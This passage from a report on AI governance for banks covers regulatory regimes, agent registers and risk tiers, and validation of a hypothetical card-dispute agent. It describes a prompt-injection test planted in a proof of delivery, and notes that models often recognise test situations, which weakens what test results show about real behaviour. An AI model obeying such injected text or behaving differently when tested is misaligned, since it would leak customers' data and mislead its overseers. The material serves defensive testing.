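Singapore has two texts, which were issued by different bodies and are not equally binding. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all AI at the financial institutions MAS regulates, so they would apply to the hypothetical bank's scorecard, assistant and agent if it had a branch there. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and MAS plans a consultation on agents in 2027.

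In a draft published for comment in November 2025, MAS proposed that institutions identify where they use AI, keep an inventory of those uses, and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The controls would depend on the rating. Banks already follow a similar routine for predictive models, but the draft would also cover AI whose output is not a quantitative estimate.

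An institution that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but how well it follows them can affect how MAS assesses its risk and therefore how closely MAS supervises it. This makes the guidelines stronger than the OCC's framework, which sets no expectations for banks.

The second text comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees Singapore's digital economy. This is the framework that Withers analysed. IMDA published it in January 2026 and updated it in May. It is voluntary, it covers only agents, and it applies to companies in all sectors, whether they build an agent or buy one. It has four parts:

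- assess the risks before release, and limit them by restricting what the agent can do and reach
- make people meaningfully accountable for it
- put technical controls in place throughout its life
- give the people who use the agent the information and training to use it responsibly

IMDA's order suits the failures of the dispute agent because the bank first considers whether the agent should have a particular power, whereas a routine built for the scorecard would start by checking whether the agent's decisions are accurate. A retailer or hospital group with no history of model risk management would probably find IMDA's guidance easier to start with than a banking text. Following it does not protect a company from liability, since existing law still applies to whatever its agents do.

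### Binding law in Europe, supervisory expectations in Britain

Of the texts discussed here, only the EU's AI Act imposes legally binding duties specific to AI on companies in every sector. It can apply to a company outside the EU if the use of a system's output in the EU affects people there. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to uses it lists as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and choosing whom to hire. Many companies outside finance will encounter these duties through their hiring software.

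The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The delay does not affect every duty in the Act. Those for suppliers of general-purpose models, for instance, have applied since August 2025.

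A company's duties depend on its role. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. When a loan officer uses a scoring system at work, the bank, not the officer, is the deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must, among other things, arrange human oversight and keep logs. Those using AI for credit scoring must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. A bank can meet some of its duties, including monitoring the system, by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes.

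A provider has heavier duties than a deployer, such as preparing technical documentation and having the system assessed before use. A company becomes a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own scoring system can therefore be both provider and deployer.

If the hypothetical bank lent to people in the EU, its scorecard could be high-risk, provided that it counts as an AI system under the Act, which a simple statistical formula might not. Card disputes and customer letters are not obviously on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties probably would not apply to the agent that pays out money. The Act's categories reflect effects on people's safety and rights, and a refusal of credit can harm someone more than a disputed $60 charge. But a bank that used those categories to rank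 its own systems would give the dispute agent too little attention. For a large company, breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), set out model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which has been in force since 17 May 2024. The statement applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk from a model's weaknesses.

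SS1/23 applies more widely than SR 26-2 because of a small difference in how they define a model. The PRA's definition allows qualitative output, so a language model that drafts letters can qualify. SS1/23 has no separate principle for AI. In an April 2024 letter to the government, the Bank of England and the PRA cited it among the existing rules and expectations that apply to AI in banks.

Agents only partly fit this approach. The language model inside the dispute agent can come under SS1/23, and the bank would then have to validate it. The agent's access to customer files and payment systems is not a model under any definition, so the PRA would have to rely on its separate expectations about operational resilience and outsourcing to cover it. A supervisory statement is not law, but the PRA can ask a bank to explain and correct any shortfall.

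### The dispute over the US exclusion

The US agencies say they are waiting because the technology is moving too fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that definitive guidance is impractical. The argument has some merit. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years, but equally detailed guidance on agents might be obsolete in two. Some officials also worry about burdening harmless uses. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI. But a regulator could achieve that by scaling its expectations to the risk, without excluding riskier uses from its guidance.

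Critics see a gap in guidance that each bank has to fill alone. Stanley concludes that this gap does not excuse banks from facing the risks. A bank with a handful of validators then has to design controls for agents from scratch, much as BNY does with far greater resources. A group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee is concerned about recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Such limits on examiners matter more when a regulator has no specific rules for agents, because it then depends on examiners to raise problems.

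Others think the gap is smaller than it looks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools to check that these systems operate safely. Cain, in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, notes that the council through which US regulators coordinate their examinations has no dedicated booklet on AI and applies its existing expectations instead. The OCC took a similar view in November when it told examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk.

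This last view is right about what examiners are allowed to do, but less convincing about how to find the problems. Existing reviews of decisions and of access rights would both miss the dispute agent's email to a merchant. The OCC's framework helps by assigning both subjects to the same examiner, but the bank still has to devise a test that would catch the email.

Singapore's example weakens the argument for waiting. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has issued general expectations for all AI, given institutions a year to prepare, and left specific work on agents for 2027. The US agencies could have done the same in April. But MAS evidently agrees with the US agencies that regulators need to do more work on agents before setting specific expectations for them.

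The table lists the main texts by how they apply to generative models and agents.

| Regime | Scope | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Predictive models, mainly at banks above $30 billion; excludes generative and agentic AI | Non-binding guidance | 17 April 2026 |
| US: OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Mainly generative and agentic AI at banks the OCC supervises | Aid for examiners; no new requirements | 4 November 2026 |
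| US: state playbook | AI, including generative AI, at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbanks | Aid for examiners | 16 September 2026 |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | All AI at financial institutions | Not law, but can affect MAS's risk assessment | Effective 7 October 2027 |
| Singapore: IMDA framework | Agents in all sectors | Voluntary | January 2026, updated May 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses in all sectors, including credit scoring and hiring | Law, with fines | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
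| UK: PRA SS1/23 | Models, including those with qualitative output, at banks using their own capital models | Supervisory expectations | In force since 17 May 2024 |

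## Registering and ranking every system and agent

Nearly all of these texts assume that a company knows which AI it uses. The hypothetical bank built its register for models like the scorecard. Before it can add the drafting assistant and the dispute agent, it has to decide whether each entry stands for a model, a use of a model, or a type of agent together with what that agent is allowed to do.

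### What one entry stands for

A register of models helps the bank trace faults. If a supplier withdraws a version of its language model, the bank can look up that version and see that it is affected. But if the assistant and the agent both run on that model, a single entry for it doesn't show that one drafts letters and the other pays refunds.

A list of models also leaves out rule-based software, which the April US guidance excludes from its definition of a model (Protiviti, 2026). A bank that registered only models could therefore list the drafting model in the OCC's example but miss the riskier rule-based agent that moves money.

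Registering AI by use records risk where it arises. Singapore's draft guidelines for financial institutions left the unit of registration open, asking for an up-to-date inventory of AI "use cases, systems or models", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, though they called for a risk assessment of each instance of use, according to Hogan Lovells. But uses have no natural size, so one manager might register "customer letters" as a single use while another registers ten kinds of letter. The name of a use also reveals little about what a system can do, since "settling card disputes" describes an agent that recommends refunds as well as one that pays them.

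At the other extreme, the bank could register every running copy of an agent. If it starts a new copy of the dispute agent for each case, it would add 2,000 identical entries a day, or 730,000 a year. Oswal and Cadeddu expect that if a person must register each agent before it acts, staff will either skip registration or, when it becomes a bottleneck, run agents outside the controls to avoid it.

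The bank can instead register the type of agent. One entry then covers every copy with the same purpose, model, instructions, tools and limits, and software gives each copy an identifier that points to the entry. A copy with an extra tool is a new type and needs its own entry. The bank could sensibly register the assistant by use and the agent by type, and keep a separate record of the supplier's model that links to both.

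A register is more useful if it also records how agents depend on each other. Narayanan and Nagaraj store theirs as a graph in which each agent points to the agents that rely on its output. In their simulation of 17 agents, when a trade-execution agent failed its test, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and the other ten kept running. With an ordinary list, someone would have had to work out which six to stop.

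### What an entry contains

The OCC's framework suggests that a bank document what a system should and should not do, who or what may start it, what it can access, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster adds that the register may link these boundaries to the system's owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity plans.

Suppose that on registering the dispute agent, the bank sets its refund limit at $500, so that the 40 larger refunds each day go to an employee. The agent's entry might look like this:

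| Field | Entry for the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle customers' disputes over card charges |
| Forbidden uses | Credit decisions, closing accounts, complaints about the bank's own fees |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name, with a named deputy |
| Started by | The case system, when a customer files a dispute |
| Model and version | The supplier's model with its exact version, and the current version of the agent's instructions |
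| Data | Customer files, card transactions, delivery records, and documents from customers and merchants |
| Tools and permissions | Read the data above; update the case; email the merchant concerned; issue one refund per case, up to $500 |
| Autonomy | Pays up to $500 without review; an employee approves anything larger |
| Risk tier | 2, on the scoring below |
| Fallback | Staff take over the queue, starting with the cases nearest their legal deadline |

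The owner should be a person, not a committee or department. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether a bank could, without first making a phone call, name the individual accountable for each agent running in its critical processes.

The tools field needs to include each tool's limits as well as its name, because "email" could mean messaging one merchant or every customer. The problem is worst for agents that operate a computer and browser directly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such an agent can take any action a person could take with the same equipment. An entry that lists only "browser" is nearly useless, so the bank would also have to record which accounts the agent can log in to.

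Listing the documents that outsiders supply is worthwhile for a different reason: they are where a prompt injection would arrive.

### Finding what nobody registered

A register misses any agent whose builder doesn't fill in the form, however good the form is. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a company has to measure how many agents it has, because anyone who can call a supplier's model from a program can create one. They give no count of unregistered agents. Surveys of employees would be a weak substitute because they count only people who admit to using a tool, and because a single unregistered agent with access to payments matters more than a large number of employees using AI to edit emails.

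The bank can search in several places, each with its own blind spot.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Connections from the bank's machines to known AI suppliers | Personal phones, models running on a local machine, AI inside software the bank already uses |
| Credentials | Accounts and access keys issued to programs | Agents that borrow an employee's login, keys an employee bought privately |
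| Code and deployment records | Agents that the bank's developers built or launched | Agents that staff assembled in a supplier's online tool |
| Expense records | Subscriptions on company cards and invoices | Free accounts, AI bundled into an existing contract |
| Settings of purchased software | AI features that someone has switched on | Features the supplier added after the last check |

The last row is easy to neglect. If the supplier of the bank's customer database adds an assistant that summarises calls, the bank pays no new invoice, issues no new credential and sends traffic to the same address as before. Someone has to read the supplier's release notes and check the administrator's settings to find the assistant.

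Oswal and Cadeddu consider comparing the results harder and more revealing than collecting them. A running program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code is much more worrying than an agent that exists in code but never runs, which is harmless. They have written the scanning software but have not yet added it to their working product.

They have had more success with a second method, which looks for unregistered actions. Their system refuses any action that no rule permits and records the refusal, so an operator learns that an agent tried to do something new. It keeps one row for each type of action, because a refused agent may retry endlessly and fill the log. This method works only for agents that already send their requests through the system.

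A company can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many agents both have missed. Suppose a search of credentials finds 30 unregistered agents and a search of network traffic finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The traffic search found 18 of the 30 agents on the credentials list, or 60%. If the 24 agents it found are also 60% of all unregistered agents, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but an agent that escapes one often escapes the other, for instance when an employee runs it on a personal laptop with a private key. The number missing is therefore probably higher than four.

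Few companies can search everywhere at once. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), Singapore's financial regulator allows institutions to phase in its new guidelines. A bank could likewise search in phases, starting with systems and agents that can move money or change customer records. Where employees build agents on a single internal platform, as at BNY, the platform could create each agent's register entry automatically.

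### Ranking by consequence

Once a system is in the register, the bank gives it a risk tier. The OCC's framework gives consequences, authority and human oversight more weight than technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster's list of factors also includes whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how far the system's permissions extend, and which other systems depend on it.

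IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides what to do within those limits. An agent that follows a detailed script can do a lot of damage if the script has it make a payment at the end, whereas a highly autonomous agent can do little if it only has access to a sealed test environment.

Regulators and industry disagree about whether complexity should also count. Singapore's draft guidelines for financial institutions included it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, objected to using it as a primary driver, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI and how much it relies on it. The industry has the better argument here, even though it has an interest in lighter rules. Complexity makes errors harder to find, which is a reason to test a system more thoroughly,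 but it doesn't increase the size of an error such as a wrong refund. IMDA has nevertheless added system complexity to its own list of risk factors.

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn most of these factors into a score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the impact of the worst plausible error, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of points for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20: 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes, and 5 for each that makes irreversible changes. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in Tier 1, the strictest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose these constants for a simulation, so a bank would have to set its own.

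The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. In their example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 and lands in Tier 3. Simply adding the tool weights to I × A would give it 32 and rank it near the top. They say that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, which is true only of agents that score low on everything else. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 5 scores 27.0 without tools, and eight read-only tools would raise it to 28.6, which puts it in Tier 1.

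The bank scores the assistant first. It rates the impact at 5 because a wrong letter could mislead a customer, and the autonomy at 1 because an employee approves every letter. The tool score is 3 because the assistant can read accounts and write drafts. The total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, which puts the assistant in Tier 3.

The bank rates the impact of the dispute agent, with its $500 limit, at 7, partly because the agent could disclose a customer's file. Its autonomy score is 4, because it issues routine refunds without review and sends only exceptions to a person. Reading transactions and customer files adds 1 to the tool score, reading couriers' delivery records adds another 1, and updating the case adds 2.5. Sending emails and issuing refunds add 5 each, because the bank may not be able to get either back. The tool score is therefore 14.5 and the total is 22.6, which puts the agent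 in Tier 2.

The formula does not work for the scorecard, which has no tools and only produces scores that a cut-off or a loan officer acts on. Even with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2, the scorecard gets only 12.0, which would move the model the bank uses to decide who gets a loan from its top tier to its bottom one. The formula measures what an agent might do, but the danger in a scorecard is that the bank relies on a wrong estimate thousands of times. The simplest solution is to rank each system as a model and as an agent, where both apply, and keep the stricter result, which leaves the scorecard in Tier 1.

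The score does not depend on how the agent reaches its decisions. If the bank replaced the dispute agent's language model with fixed rules but kept its tools and limits, the agent's ranking would stay the same, which fits the OCC's example.

### Raising the refund limit

Suppose the card department wants to raise the agent's limit from $500 to $5,000, and none of the 40 larger refunds exceeds the new limit. The agent would again pay all 800 itself. If a fault made it pay the maximum in each of its 2,000 cases, the bank could lose $10 million in a day instead of $1 million. The bank therefore raises the impact from 7 to 8. It also raises the autonomy from 4 to 5, because in practice the agent would no longer refer any refunds to a person.

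| System | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Dispute agent, $500 limit | 7 | 4 | 14.5 | 22.6 | 2 |
| Dispute agent, $5,000 limit | 8 | 5 | 14.5 | 29.8 | 1 |
| Scorecard | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12.0 | 1, ranked as a model |

The agent moves to Tier 1, although its model, instructions and tools have not changed. A register that listed tools without their limits would not show the move. The bank should decide the new tier before anyone raises the limit, because the stricter tier requires more work. Narayanan and Nagaraj, for example, require at least 500 sample runs for a Tier 1 agent and 200 for Tier 2.

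The result depends on judgement. If the card department kept the impact rating at 7, the total would be 26.8 and the agent would stay in Tier 2. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner choose the ratings and the chief risk officer countersign them. The bank could also adopt a rule that any agent able to pay more than $1,000 without review belongs in Tier 1, whatever its score.

### How registers go wrong

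Departments that want to avoid the top tier can also split an agent up. The card department could divide the disputes among ten agents, each with 200 cases a day and a $5,000 limit. None of them could lose more than $1 million in a day, so the department might rate each at an impact of 7 and keep all ten in Tier 2. Together they could still lose $10 million, and because they share a model, they would probably fail together. There are good reasons to split an agent. For example, IMDA mentions that each part can then have narrower permissions. The bank can allow splitting and still rank agents as a group when they share both a purpose and a model, or when they pass work to one another.

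Entries can also become outdated when nobody is trying to evade the rules. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that editing an agent's instructions can change its purpose even when the model stays the same. Their software therefore stores a hash of the instructions, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and regularly checks which model version the supplier is running. The hash changes whether someone corrects a typo or adds a sentence that lets the dispute agent accept any receipt as proof, so a person has to read the change and decide whether to revise the entry, the tier or both.

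Permissions are the hardest part of an entry to keep current, because they can grow without any change to the agent. Suppose the dispute agent's account belongs to a group of card-services accounts. If the IT department gives that group access to mortgage files, the agent can read them too. A scan of the agent's configuration would miss this, because the change happened in the bank's access system. To catch it, the bank would have to compare the permissions in the register with those in the access system, preferably every night, and ask the agent's owner to explain any difference.

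## Testing before release and after every change

Once the dispute agent has a register entry and a risk tier, the bank can test whether it does its job within its limits. The validators need a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, where refunds move no real money and emails don't reach merchants. They also need a new method, because a backtest like the scorecard's would catch only the errors that are discovered later.

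### Adapting validation to generated text

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by seven specialists at Wells Fargo, adapts both halves of validation to language models. The hypothetical bank did not design its supplier's language model, so a validator checking conceptual soundness examines the bank's own choices. The validator asks why the bank picked this model, how it wrote the instructions and set the degree of randomness, and whether its test examples resemble real letters.

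The Wells Fargo paper also discusses whether a simpler method would work as well. For a change-of-address notice, a template with blanks might match the drafting assistant, in which case the bank would have no reason to accept a language model's errors. The paper gives less guidance on explaining why a model wrote what it did, and calls for considerable research on that problem.

Outcomes analysis changes more, because a letter has no later outcome to compare it with. The Wells Fargo specialists keep the term but have validators check the output itself for quality, false statements and offensive language. Validators also reword inputs to see whether the output changes, and group similar inputs to find where the model does badly. For example, the assistant might handle address changes well but letters to bereaved relatives poorly, and an average over all letters would hide the difference.

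Validators can check for false statements by generating several answers to the same question and comparing them, since invented details tend to vary. This check misses mistakes that the model repeats every time, so validators also need people to read a sample of the answers.

The paper does not cover agents or tool calls. Its version of human-in-the-loop control keeps a model's output out of any automated workflow. The drafting assistant meets that condition because an employee reads every letter, but the dispute agent is an automated workflow. The bank has to test the agent's actions as well as its text.

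### Deciding what counts as a pass

The bank should write down acceptable results and forbidden actions before it runs tests. Suppose a customer disputes a $60 charge for a parcel that never came. The agent may refund the $60 after checking the delivery record, or pass the case to an employee if the record is unclear. Refunding the $60 without checking the record is unacceptable, even though the refund is the right result.

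The forbidden actions for this agent would include:

- refunding more than $500, or refunding the same case twice
- sending a merchant information about the customer's other payments
- following instructions that it finds in a customer's or merchant's document

Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum acceptable results, which they call "floors", before the test runs begin. Under their scheme, an agent that fails a safety floor does not get approval, however good its average performance. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of cases can still have an excellent average. The bank might tolerate wrong decisions in 2% of test runs but no disclosure of a customer's file in any run.

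### Ordinary, rare and hostile cases

The validators can get ordinary cases by drawing past disputes at random and replacing the customers' details. A few hundred of these disputes will include hardly any unusual cases, so the validators have to deliberately add some, such as a bankrupt merchant, a customer who has died, or a legal deadline that expires tomorrow.

Some test cases should require the agent to hand over the task or refuse it, because an agent that completes tasks well may be poor at recognising when it shouldn't. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the tasks labelled "go" at least once in three tries, but none of the 18 labelled "divert".

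The validators should also introduce faults in the systems the agent uses, for example by making the courier's database time out or return half a record. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults like these into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Most models handled them well, along with renamed fields and changed date formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and the effect varied widely between models. The bank can easily test for this by writing each dispute in several ways, including with the misspellings and abbreviations many customers use.

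For hostile cases, the validators act as dishonest customers and merchants. To test for prompt injection, they might add a line to a proof of delivery stating that the bank has approved the release of the customer's full file. They should try this in every place the register entry lists as open to text from outsiders. If an attempt fails, they should reword it and try again, as an attacker would. Rabanser and colleagues did not test attacks, so a good score on their measures is not evidence of resistance to them.

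*FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against callers who are trying to commit fraud. The correct response can be to refuse the request, escalate the case or keep a fraud control in place. A bank that scored its agent only on completed refunds would count these responses as failures.

The expected answers need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose significantly once they dropped the faulty tasks. At the bank, two employees could settle each test dispute separately, and the validators could drop or rewrite any case where the two employees disagree.

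### Running each case several times

If an agent settles a particular dispute correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, its chance of settling it correctly eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all k attempts pass^k, and the chance of succeeding on at least one of them pass@k. A supplier may prefer to quote pass@k, which is always at least as high. Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can discard the failed attempts, as a programmer can with code that doesn't work. Pass^k suits the bank better, because it can't discard a refund it has already paid to a fraudster.

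An agent can also average 90% over many different disputes if its failures are concentrated in some of them. Suppose it handles four-fifths of disputes correctly every time and the remaining fifth correctly half the time. Its average is still 90%, but it would now handle about 80% of disputes correctly eight times in a row. The bank should much prefer this agent to one that fails at random, because it can look for what the difficult fifth have in common and send those cases to staff.

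Agents can be inconsistent on repeated attempts, and their success can vary widely between tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 customer-support tasks at an invented financial company, such as replacing cards and disputing transactions. The agents had to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents, and a task needed 9.5 tool calls on average. The best agent succeeded on 25.5% of attempts, and no agent succeeded on all four attempts for more than 13.4% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with a 25.5% success rate would have succeeded on all four attempts for only 0.4% of tasks. This suggests that the agents were fairly dependable on a small group of tasks and rarely or never succeeded on many others.

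Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed, the best success rate was only 39.7%. Newer models do better. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same project, had reached 51.3% by the start of December 2026. Artificial Analysis reports this score as an average and gives no figure for repeated success.

In *DMAIC-Bench*, the GLM model solved 54% of the "go" tasks at least once but only 31% on all three tries. These tests are deliberately hard, and a bank's everyday disputes may be much easier, so the bank cannot use their results to estimate its own agent's failure rate.

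*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a workable routine, which is to run each task five times with identical settings and then remove runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed test environment. The bank could do the same but should count those failures separately, because a customer whose case stops halfway is left waiting for an answer, whatever the cause.

The validators should also compare the steps across the five runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. Order matters for the dispute agent, for example in when it sends the email that discloses a customer's file.

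### How many runs are enough

A forbidden action may be too rare to appear in testing. If the agent takes one in a share p of its runs, the probability of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p, the value at which this probability falls to 5%, is about 3/n. The table applies this bound to the bank's 2,000 cases a day.

| Clean test runs | Failure rate still possible | Dispute cases a day |
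|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Narayanan and Nagaraj set a minimum of 200 test runs for a Tier 2 agent, such as the dispute agent with its $500 limit. Even if the agent passed all 200, it could be mishandling 30 cases a day. The bank might accept that rate for small errors in refund amounts, but it is unlikely to accept it for leaked files.

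One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 475 runs instead of 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. If the developers correct the fault, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full, because they came from a different version of the agent. The bank would need about three million clean runs to show that a leak happens in fewer than one case in a million. Needing so many runs is a practical reason to follow Nagaraj and Lee and remove the agent's ability to cause such serious harm.

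The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test cases resemble real ones. Three hundred runs of the same ten disputes would not satisfy it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variation between runs of one case from the differences between cases. With M cases and N runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

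(τ² + v/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across cases, and v is the average variance of a single run around its own case's rate. More repeats shrink only the second term. For the agent that always gets four-fifths of disputes right and the rest half the time, τ² is 0.04 and v is 0.05. The bank could spend 500 runs on it in several ways.

| Design | Standard error of the success rate |
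|---|---|
| 500 cases, once each | 1.3 percentage points |
| 100 cases, 5 times each | 2.2 percentage points |
| 10 cases, 50 times each | 6.4 percentage points |

Running 500 cases once gives the best estimate of the overall rate, but it cannot show which disputes the agent gets right only some of the time. A sensible compromise is to run many ordinary cases once or twice and save further repeats for cases where results vary or a mistake would be serious. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeats cannot make up for an unrepresentative mix of cases. If the bank tests only disputes over parcels, for example, it won't learn how the agent handles disputes over hotel bookings.

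### Grading the result and the steps

The simplest way to grade a run is to check the final state of the bank's records, for example whether the right customer received the right refund. This misses runs that reach the right final state without following the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in six regulated fields and graded the final state and the process separately. Of the 840 runs, 69% reached the right final state, but only 14% also followed the required process. The gap was widest in banking, where 132 of 140 runs reached the right final state and only 8 passed both checks.

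One example is a card dispute. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments such as debit card transactions, a bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing. If it does, it must tell the customer when they report the error and give an address for the confirmation. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice, so the filed dispute doesn't show whether an agent gave it.

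The 14% figure does not mean that the other 86% of runs broke the law, because the requirements are the researchers' own translation of regulations and company procedures, and failing a single item, however minor, fails the whole run. The choice of checks can also change the result substantially. When GPT-5.4 could submit disputes directly, without software that waited for the customer's confirmation, under 1% of its runs passed both checks. After the researchers removed the checks on the method of submission, 18% of the same runs passed. A bank comparing two versions of an agent therefore has to use the same checks for both.

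Ordinary code can check many of the dispute agent's steps, such as whether it opened the delivery record before paying, whether the refund was within the limit, and whether any email contained details of other card payments. These checks give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run.

Other requirements depend on meaning, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. The bank can have people grade these, or use another language model as a grader and check its work. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) advises against asking an AI grader broad questions, such as whether a message is ethical. Instead, people should list statements that would be true of an acceptable message. For a refused refund, one statement might be "The message gives the reason for the refusal and the deadline for challenging it."

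### Correcting for the grader's errors

An AI grader sometimes misses bad runs and sometimes flags good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad runs it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs it clears. To measure both, people grade a sample of runs without seeing the AI grader's verdicts, and the validators compare the human grades with those verdicts.

The flagged runs consist of the bad runs that the grader catches and the good runs that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation and solves it for the true rate:

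true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the dispute agent's test runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of bad runs is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 runs, the grader would flag 80, of which about 32 would be bad and 48 good. It would also miss three or four bad runs.

When failures are rare, small errors in the specificity matter a lot. Suppose the AI grader cleared 95 of 100 runs that people had graded as good. Its real specificity could then plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. At 92%, the formula gives a true failure rate of zero, and at 98% it gives almost 7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which runs people should grade to narrow it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge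 Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the formula's denominator approaches zero.

The grader in Yu and colleagues' benchmark shows why the bank has to measure these figures on its own cases. On 120 runs that an expert had reviewed, the grader flagged 89% of the bad runs and passed 85% of the good ones. About 95% of the runs it flagged were bad, but mainly because more than three-quarters of all the runs in the sample were bad. If 3.5% of the bank's runs were bad, the same grader would flag about 17% of all runs, and fewer than one flag in five would be right. The 89% and 85% may also be too high, because the researchers had used those runs to refine the grader.

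The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same across all cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. A bank that did the same could get inaccurate results if its graded sample contained only simple disputes, because the grader probably makes more mistakes on complicated ones.

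In a test of 1,000 runs, bank staff can read all 80 flagged runs and a random sample of the rest, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the correction formula alone. The formula is more useful when there are too many runs to read, or when the bank wants to compare two versions of the agent that the grader has scored.

### Starting with a few real cases

Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Test systems also differ from live ones in other ways, such as cleaner data and faster responses. Hsu and colleagues want each result to come with a statement of how closely the test matched the real deployment, including any known differences.

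After the tests, the bank could have the agent propose decisions on live disputes while employees continue to make them. It could then let the agent settle 5% of cases, or 100 a day, with an employee checking each one the same day. If the agent mishandles 1% of cases, the bank will have one bad case a day to correct, instead of the 20 it would have if the agent settled every case. After 30 days without a forbidden action, the bank would have 3,000 live runs and an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of such actions.

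The bank should choose the 5% at random. Starting the agent on simple disputes would be safer but would provide evidence only about simple disputes. The month of checks would also miss errors discovered later, for instance when a merchant proves that a parcel did arrive. The bank can raise the agent's share in steps and keep part of the old team until there has been time to discover those errors.

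Breeden argues that testing before release can never be enough for generative models, and that continuous monitoring should be the primary control. He is right that no test set covers everything customers will write. But monitoring often detects a harmful action only after the agent has taken it, while testing can reveal the same weakness before real money is at risk. The harder an agent's actions are to reverse, the more the bank should spend on testing before release.

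### Retesting after a change

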